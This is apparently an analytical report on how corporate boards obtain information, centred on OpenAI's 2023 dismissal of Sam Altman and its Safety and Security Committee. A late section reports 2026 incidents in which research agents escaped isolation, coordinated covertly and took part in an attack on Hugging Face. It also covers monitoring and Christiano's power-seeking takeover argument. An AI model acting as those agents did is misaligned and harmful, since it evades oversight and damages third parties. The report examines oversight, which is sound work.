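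Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns in the two crisis years. Outside the crisis, scores were not associated with share returns, so shareholders may give managers little reward for strong risk controls until something goes wrong. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which found that borrowers defaulted less often at mortgage lenders with more powerful risk managers. Keys and colleagues measured that power by the risk manager's share of the five best-paid executives' total pay.

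A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a stronger risk officer, so the officer need not have caused the better results. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks hit hardest by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, which suggests that a bank's culture may shape both its risk-taking and its risk management. To address the problem, they compared each bank with itself in different years from 1995 to 2010, and stronger risk management was still linked to lower tail risk. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain all of this link, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach raise the same difficulty in a survey of research on boards. Companies choose their directors, so a link between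 a type of board and good results partly reflects which companies choose that type.

Directors' own knowledge seems to matter too. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau and Thum (2024) cite their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. In the American data, banks whose independent directors had more financial experience tended to have weaker risk management functions, so some banks may treat the two as substitutes.

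None of these researchers observed what boards were told. A powerful risk officer might help a bank by informing its directors, or by stopping a bad trade before the directors needed to hear about it. The results suggest that independent risk officers are worthwhile, but they don't show that better-informed boards are the reason.

### When withholding stops paying

Crawford and Sobel model a single exchange, but executives and directors work together for years, which gives executives more reason to be candid. An executive caught shading one report may lose the board's trust on everything else. That risk encourages candour only if the board eventually learns the truth, which is uncertain when the danger is a rare accident. Suppose an executive's favourable reports conceal a 5% chance of a serious incident with each release. After ten releases, there is still about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that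 nothing has gone wrong and the executive's record looks perfect. A board can learn faster by asking executives to predict test results before the tests are run.

Concern for reputation can also make people less candid. Adams and Ferreira discuss this in the case of directors, who may slant their advice to steer the chief executive. Wanting a reputation for honesty weakens the temptation, but Adams and Ferreira expect it to persist as long as directors care more about a reputation for serving shareholders. An executive who sincerely believes that a faster launch is good for the company, or for the world, could similarly justify slanting what they tell the board.

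Officers have their own legal duty of oversight, which makes lying riskier. But bad faith is much harder to prove when a report was accurate and vague. Liability therefore discourages false statements more than broad ones, and the executive in Sobel and Crawford's model needs only broad ones.

Evidence that the board can check changes the problem more fundamentally. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with 1981 models by Grossman and by Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the executive can show the board the authentic record or say nothing. If executives always said nothing, the board would assume the average, 5.5. Anyone with a 6 or more would then do better by showing the record. Silence would now suggest a score between 1 and 5,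 with an average of 3, so executives with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. By the same reasoning, those with a 3 would show theirs, and then those with a 2. In the end only an executive with a 1 stays silent, so the board can infer that score from silence.

This works only if directors know that a record exists and can understand it. If they can't tell whether a test was run, executives with poor results can stay silent and appear to have nothing to report. In the invented company, the executive who wanted to launch could have given the board a complete and accurate record of the 20 attempts and still left out the safety team's suggestion of more testing. To notice that omission, directors would have needed someone else to give them a list of every test that staff had proposed, completed or abandoned.

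## What OpenAI's board was told before it dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Four days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, OpenAI agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

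Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, worked at the company. The other three were the independent directors: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the remaining seats.

Details came out slowly. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review of the dismissal. Toner described the board's complaints on a podcast that May. Much of the rest comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, who accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition for the case on 1 October 2025, and several former insiders testified at the trial in the spring of 2026. The jury found against Musk (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI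 and Sam Altman*). His claims were about OpenAI's change of purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

### The complaints and the replies

Toner's best-known complaint is that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and that directors learned of the release on Twitter (Bloomberg, 2024). At the trial she added that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

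Altman appears to accept that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's release. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of her claims, includes his reply. He said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. Staff also had low expectations, and the highest guess in a betting pool on the number of first-week users was 100,000. The review concludes that the failure to tell the board would be serious only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation the board had set, and nobody has made one public.

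His answer is good on the model's abilities, since directors would have learned little about GPT-3.5 from a warning that they could not already have found out. It is weaker on the release itself, because ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser talk to the model, and a board might expect to hear about a decision to allow that.

Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, even though he constantly presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly and had always meant this to be temporary. It also said he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it.

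The same sceptical review points out that OpenAI gave this explanation during an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when lying would have been risky. The review also reports finding no public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest. He had told a Senate hearing only that he had no equity. But OpenAI's explanation covers only whether Altman stood to profit, and not why the directors did not know that he owned the fund. A board has to judge which of its members are independent, and legal ownership of a company fund bears on that even if it brings in no money.

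Toner's complaint about safety was the vaguest, and she gave no example in the interview. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, later said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that people accused Altman of deceiving some directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. The two reporters spoke to more than a hundred people and found many smaller incidents but no single decisive one.

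Two other disputes involve GPT-4, the more powerful model that OpenAI released in March 2023. One is about new features said to have been approved by a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor, and the other is about a test of the model in India. Both are about whether the right people had reviewed GPT-4 before others used it.

The trial produced a more concrete example, although it concerns what Altman told a colleague rather than the board. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, whose account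 did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI's lawyer used that name when asking Sutskever about the same dispute. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that he was giving an opinion on facts Molo still had to prove. If Murati did send the model to the safety board, Molo was wrong about the missing review, though he could still be right about the false statement.

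The last dispute was about the board's membership. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Altman tried to have her removed. According to people familiar with the conversations, who spoke to the New York Times, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go. McCauley called that account of her view "absolutely false". Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection of events, but has not gone through the details in public. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought the paper close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish, had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had at one point supported it.

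### How Sutskever's memo reached the directors

Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal. He did not propose it because most of the board seemed friendly with Altman. That changed when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons.

Toner has said the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. She has also said that in October 2023 two executives described experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before, and sent the directors screenshots and documents. Press reports identified the two as Sutskever and Murati, but in 2024 their lawyers denied that either had approached the board. Murati wrote to staff that individual directors had come to her for feedback about Altman and that she had told them nothing he did not already know.

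According to the deposition, after Sutskever talked to the independent directors, he was asked, most likely by D'Angelo, for supporting screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing e-mail, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

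According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written the memo. Republic World reported that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, Sutskever described a less organised process, in which he wanted Altman gone for a long time and a request for screenshots followed.

Most or all of those screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the memo's stories, including those about GPT-4 Turbo and Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Murati had heard the Y Combinator story from Brad Lightcap, another executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap or ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to people named in the memo, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it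 to.

The memo listed several people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them, and recalled no discussion of doing so. He had believed Murati completely. When asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he said it could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

The independent directors had therefore obtained information without relying on the chief executive, but it came mainly through one other person. The fifty-two pages may have looked like a large body of evidence, but much of it came from Murati, and Sutskever had selected and arranged it. That does not make it false, and Murati has since repeated the central GPT-4 Turbo allegation under oath, which is better evidence than the directors had in 2023. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever also runs a competitor,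 but he still has a financial interest in OpenAI, and his testimony could reduce the company's value.

### What the WilmerHale review found

When Altman returned, OpenAI formed a new board. Its chair, Bret Taylor, and another member, the economist Larry Summers, formed a special committee to examine the dismissal. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI executives.

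OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings but not the report. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal, and that the directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. It found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved fast and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

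Taylor announced that the board had unanimously concluded Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He also told reporters that there had been a significant breakdown in trust and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Altman rejoined the board the same day.

The two sides have since disagreed about a sentence in the summary. According to that sentence, the directors did not dismiss Altman because of worries about OpenAI's finances, how safe or secure its products were, how fast it was developing them, or what it had told customers, partners and investors. After Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers replied that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required Altman's replacement. But Toner had complained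 that directors could not trust what Altman told them, including about safety processes, not that a particular model was dangerous. Her complaint is compatible with WilmerHale's finding about a loss of trust.

According to OpenAI's summary of the investigation, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it could still have justified his dismissal. The summary does not cover whether the directors who dismissed him were told about ChatGPT in advance, knew about the Startup Fund or received accurate information about safety reviews. It confirms that they had lost trust in Altman but does not establish whether they were right to. Companies often keep internal investigations private, so the decision not to publish the full report is not suspicious in itself. But the board that issued the summary had already endorsed Altman, which probably influenced what it included.

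### Models, procedures and conflicts

Nearly all of Toner's examples, and those that emerged later, concern procedures or personal interests rather than what OpenAI's models could do. An exception comes from Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He said that the board had not tried the model before people outside the company began using it, and that it did not know how testers had got around the model's safeguards.

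| Matter | What it concerned | What a director could have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Process: notice of a release | A list of planned releases |
| Startup Fund | Conflict of interest | A yearly declaration of Altman's interests |
| Accuracy of safety information | Process: whether controls worked | A report from the staff who ran them |
| GPT-4 features | Process: approval | The joint safety board's written decisions |
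| GPT-4 test in India | Process: review before use | A list of everyone testing the model |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Process: whether review was necessary | Kwon's advice in writing |
| Toner's seat | Dealings between directors | A conversation with McCauley |
| Testers' experience of GPT-4 | Capability | The testers' reports, or a login |

Review procedures matter to a board because it cannot test models itself. Directors who believe that a competent group has reviewed every model can reasonably spend their time on other things. If a model skipped the review, they don't know what it can do or that nobody checked, so they have no reason to look more closely. A false statement about a review may therefore do more damage than a vague one about a test score.

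The Startup Fund is less directly connected to safety, but it matters here mainly because it damaged the board's trust in Altman. A director who learns by chance that the chief executive owns a company fund will wonder what else the board hasn't been told, and may start to doubt reports on subjects unrelated to money.

### Concealment or too few questions?

One explanation for this record is that Altman kept things from the board or misstated them. Another is that the directors seldom asked questions and so found out late about things they could have discovered earlier. A new chief executive might solve the first problem, but a board that seldom asks questions would remain uninformed even under an honest one.

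Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman have given sworn evidence that supports the claim that he concealed information from the board. Fortune reported that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and concerns from senior leaders, and said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever confirmed the accusation in his memo. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination.

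These witnesses are not fully independent of one another, because Sutskever relied on Murati and the other two directors read what he wrote. Toner's complaint about safety processes is more independent, because it concerns statements Altman made to the board while she was on it. But her public account of those statements is too general for an outsider to check.

There is also good evidence that the board asked too few questions. Toner was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, which suggests that directors were used to hearing about things late. No known rule required Altman to warn them. If Labenz is right, they had not used the company's most important model, although they needed only a login to do so. Sutskever thought the dismissal was rushed because the board was "inexperienced in board matters", though he was a board member himself and could have slowed the process down.

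The events of autumn 2023 support both explanations. Within a few weeks of questioning executives other than Altman, the directors had screenshots, a memo and two senior witnesses, so they might have learned much of this sooner if they had asked sooner. But Toner said the executives had not felt able to speak before, and Sutskever sent his evidence by disappearing e-mail, so earlier questions might not have drawn useful answers.

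Weak habits seem the better explanation in the case of ChatGPT, since Altman had a plausible reason to think the release unimportant and nobody has produced an instruction that he ignored. The Startup Fund looks more like a failure of disclosure, because Altman knew that he owned it and directors had little reason to suspect that a fund with OpenAI's name on it belonged to their chief executive. If Toner's account is accurate, Altman did mislead the board about safety processes, and weak habits don't explain this because directors had asked and received false answers. The GPT-4 Turbo testimony makes her account more believable but doesn't prove it, since it shows at most that Altman misstated a safety requirement to someone else.

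Altman need not have had a general plan to deceive anyone. Farrow had the impression that Altman tends to tell people what they want to hear, and reported that in their interviews Altman talked about being a people-pleaser and having changed over time. Economic models of withholding lead to a similar expectation, since an executive who fears a board's interference has a reason to tell it less. Neither explanation makes the information more reliable for directors. Minutes showing what directors asked and what Altman answered would be more useful than further opinions about his character.

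### Why the dismissal failed

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough support to make the dismissal last. About 95% of employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The directors had made Murati interim chief executive, but she wanted Altman back, and they replaced her within two days.

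According to the letter, the company's leaders had repeatedly asked for specific facts and the board had "never provided any written evidence". The directors already had the 52-page memo. But it named the colleagues who had supplied its stories, some of whom still worked at OpenAI, and nobody seems to have checked those stories with the other people involved. Publishing the memo might have exposed those colleagues and given Altman's supporters many unchecked stories to search for errors.

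Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers that they planned to dismiss Altman, because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine the board once he suspected. The secrecy kept him from stopping the vote, but it also meant that the directors could not interview many witnesses, prepare staff or find out how Microsoft would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Farrow said that Altman went to investors and presented the board's reasons as "vaporous".

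Some people would say that the reversal corrected a bad decision, because employees knew Altman and almost all of them wanted him back. Toner has said that many signed the letter because they were about to make money from a share sale, others because they loved their teams or wanted to keep their jobs, and some because they feared retaliation if he returned. The sceptical review of her interview accepts that such motives played a part, and treats the letter as only modest evidence that the board was wrong. That seems fair, since the signatories had not seen the directors' evidence.

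The two main sources, Sutskever and Murati, changed sides because of what the dismissal was doing to OpenAI. Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting for the dismissal, and later testified that he had been trying to save the company from destruction. Murati said she had been worried about it "completely blowing up". Neither has withdrawn the substance of the accusations, and both repeated them under oath. An outsider can therefore infer little from their reversal about whether the information was true.

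By Sutskever's account, on the weekend after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Most of the board was more open to the idea than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. He also recalled that when executives warned in a meeting that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, Toner replied in effect that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit board can defend that position in principle, but it is very hard to act on when the people needed to keep the organisation running can work elsewhere.

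With more time and a habit of demanding documents, the directors could have taken smaller steps. They could have required written notice of releases, asked Kwon whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, or hired investigators before the vote instead of leaving that to their successors. Each step would have tested the allegations and left a record to show to staff and investors. Altman might have resisted, but the board could have explained open resistance to a reasonable request more easily than a general loss of trust. Most people first learned that the board had a problem with the information it was getting when it dismissed him.

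The three directors who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 had led large organisations, but Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she had worried that the replacements lacked the safety experience of those who had left. OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, more board committees, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest, and an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. The conflicts policy addressed the kind of problem the Startup Fund had raised, and the hotline let employees report concerns without relying on a disappearing e-mail. The announcement mentioned no duty for managers to tell directors about new models or the results of safety reviews. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee two months later.

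## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, had just left. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Leike accused the company of neglecting its safety culture in favour of "shiny products". At first the committee could only make recommendations. It spent 90 days reviewing how OpenAI handled safety and security, then reported to the full board.

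OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*, published in September 2024, describes the resulting changes. Altman left the committee, which became independent of management. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

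OpenAI also said that the committee would approve a new framework uniting its safety processes. The committee has a smaller role in later documents. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the framework. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents important changes to the committee "for oversight". The committee may still approve such changes in practice, but neither document requires its approval.

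### What the 2025 agreements added

OpenAI's board had created the committee's powers and could have removed them. That became harder in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee part of their terms for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review a year earlier, when OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out her terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out California's.

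Both documents keep the committee at the OpenAI Foundation and let it require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This matters because the thresholds cover a few dangers that OpenAI defined in advance, and a director may be worried about something else.

Under the California memorandum, a contract between the operating company and the Foundation will also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum describes this right as consistent with existing practice, which suggests that the committee already had something close to a veto. OpenAI must give California's attorney general a copy of the contract and advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority. But as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not said publicly which actions count as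 relating to safety and security. Nor has it published the September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers.

| Question | What the public documents provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What must the committee be told? | Leadership briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release | How soon it must hear of an incident |
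| What can it request? | Reports and information from leadership | Whether it can order a new test |
| Whom can it hire? | Nothing specific, but the company must lend the Foundation the staff and tools it reasonably needs | Whether it can pay its own experts |
| What can it stop? | The release of a model or AI system | Whether it can stop a training run |

The memorandum allows California's attorney general to hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions. It contains no similar provision for the committee, though the unpublished resolution may contain one. The Foundation is, however, entitled to use the company's resources, including its employees and models, free of charge. A committee member should therefore be able to try a model before release, which OpenAI's directors apparently did not do with GPT-4.

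If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the committee could ask for several of OpenAI's evaluators for a month and get them over the executives' objections. But those evaluators would still be company employees, and would later return to work for the executives whose decisions they had helped examine.

### Why the chair only observes the company's board

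Kolter is a director of the Foundation but not of the operating company. He attends the operating company's board and committee meetings as an observer. Both attorneys general insisted on this arrangement for the chair of the Safety and Security Committee.

The likely reason is that the company's directors still have to consider stockholders on matters other than safety and security. Someone on both boards might approve a product's sales targets in one meeting and be asked to halt the product in the next. Kolter owes a duty only to the Foundation and its mission. Under the agreements, as Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025, everything the committee decides counts as a safety and security issue, so the company's directors may not consider the cost to stockholders when they respond.

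Kolter loses little formal power by not being a director of the company, because he votes on the Foundation's board, which appoints and removes the company's directors. His access to information suffers more, because he lacks a director's right to inspect the company's records under section 220(d). As an observer, he is entitled to what the company regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it gives them about safety and security. This would not help him find a test result that executives had left out of the board's papers.

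D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, so each can use the statutory right. The committee's strongest legal way to get an evaluation log is therefore through these members, whose duties are divided. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on how the duties differ.

### How news of a model reaches the committee

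The Preparedness Framework describes the route information takes. OpenAI wrote the current version in April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company announced plans to revise it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model meant for the public. It covers a model meant only for staff if the model can carry out tasks on its own and is substantially more capable than earlier ones. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. If it decides that the framework doesn't apply, the procedure ends there, and the Safety and Security Committee may never hear of the model.

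If the framework applies, staff run a set of automated tests. Each test has a warning level, set in advance, and a score that reaches it suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has reached a threshold, or ask for slower and deeper tests. If every score is below its warning level, the group may recommend doing nothing more.

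A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protection against each. It is supposed to include evidence that the safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limits in the information. The group may also ask independent experts for an opinion.

The framework does not name the team that writes either report. The preparedness team is an obvious candidate, but the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

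"OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group sends its recommendation and reasons to OpenAI Leadership, which decides whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee then learns about the evaluations from company leadership.

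| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | The framework does not say | Safety Advisory Group |
| Safeguards Report | The framework does not say | Safety Advisory Group |
| Recommendation and reasons | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Briefing on safety evaluations | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee |
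| Periodic safety briefing | OpenAI's announcement does not say | Full board |

An evaluator's doubt about a test therefore reaches the committee only if three successive summaries include it, and the last summary comes from the leadership whose decision the committee is reviewing. Economic models of withholding give reason to avoid this arrangement.

The committee can get information outside the briefing. OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. The company keeps the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives and a record of the group's reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. Because committee members know the full documents exist, they can ask for them, which makes it harder for an executive to leave them out unnoticed.

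The framework and the agreements differ on who can overrule the chief executive. The framework lets the board reverse a decision, but gives the committee only "visibility" and the power to review decisions and demand information. The later agreements let the committee halt a release. The two are compatible if the chief executive decides on a release first and the committee can then halt it, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the framework to make this clear by September 2026.

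Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattack capability, was a harder test of the procedure. OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion after a few days of results and announced it the next day. The framework has a fast track for urgent reports to the Safety Advisory Group but none for reports to the committee. OpenAI had written that it would update the framework before any model became Critical, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it had not made the update when it rated Astra. The committee could ask whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, but the framework contained no standard for Critical models to compare them with.

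### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Like Kolter, he is an observer on the company's board. The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement about a month before the deadline.

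In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains why he accepted the position. He thinks there is a meaningful risk that people will permanently lose control of AI very soon. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

His argument starts from AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then provide more and better researchers to find the next one. He thinks this could produce superintelligent systems within months, though he is very unsure when this process might begin. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach an agent to seek power and hide what it has done. He regards the recent incidents as evidence that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

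Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He added that others should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

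He also works for the US government as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in this job he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations makes sense, since OpenAI's rivals might not want one of its directors to see the results of government tests on their models. As worded, the recusal does not limit his work for the committee, but the committee should not learn privately through him what government testers think of OpenAI's models. The government also loses his help with evaluations, which he had worked on there.

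Christiano is well placed to notice when an evaluation has stopped too early or measured the wrong thing. His appointment does more to help directors understand the information they receive than to bring them information that stays within the company's research teams.

### The delays Kolter described

When the attorneys general announced their terms, the public had no evidence that the committee had ever used its power. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Days later, Kolter said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were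 confidential.

Kolter was more forthcoming under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He testified about the two formal requests for a delay and the many requests for data that had held up other models. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

Weissman's objection no longer holds in its original form. Kolter spoke of asking for data before the committee's "final review", which implies that the company waits for the committee's review before release. That is more than the "visibility" promised in the Preparedness Framework, and it fits the California memorandum's description of an approval right that already existed in practice.

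Kolter's testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee's influence. In the passages that have attracted attention, he did not identify the delayed models or give the reasons for the delays, and OpenAI has not published its own account. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing table or a two-month wait over a model's ability to help with biological weapons. It is also unclear whether the committee found problems that management had missed or enforced conditions that management had already suggested.

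The lack of pushback may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, which would be good news. It could also mean that they are withholding information. In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, a chief executive who fears interference shares less with the board, which requires no open argument. Executives' cooperation on the models the committee asked about is little evidence of their openness about anything it did not know to ask about.

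### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack was a harder test, because it did not involve a release. The models were still inside OpenAI's research systems when they broke out. Not For Private Gain has assembled a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, and it contains several moments at which somebody could have alerted the committee:

- On 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate through an internal message board.
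- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.
- In July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

A power to halt releases would not have stopped these events, whether or not the committee heard about them. The committee's remit does include model development, but whether its approval right extends to evaluations and training runs depends on an unpublished contract.

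After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. METR, a research group that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a separate investigation. The best-documented response was to pause training and expand monitoring. OpenAI's account presents these measures as the company's decisions and does not mention the committee, so it is unclear from the account whether the directors demanded the pauses, approved them or learned of them afterwards.

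OpenAI wants its new monitoring system to produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee of part-time directors could not take part in that decision, but it could check beforehand that the system covers the right activities. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models could use tools. A director would have found this out by asking for a list of unmonitored runs.

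OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes writing structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on the rules. If it sent these documents to the committee, members could examine them well before a release, while it is still possible to prevent an escape.

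### A real check, or one that depends on management

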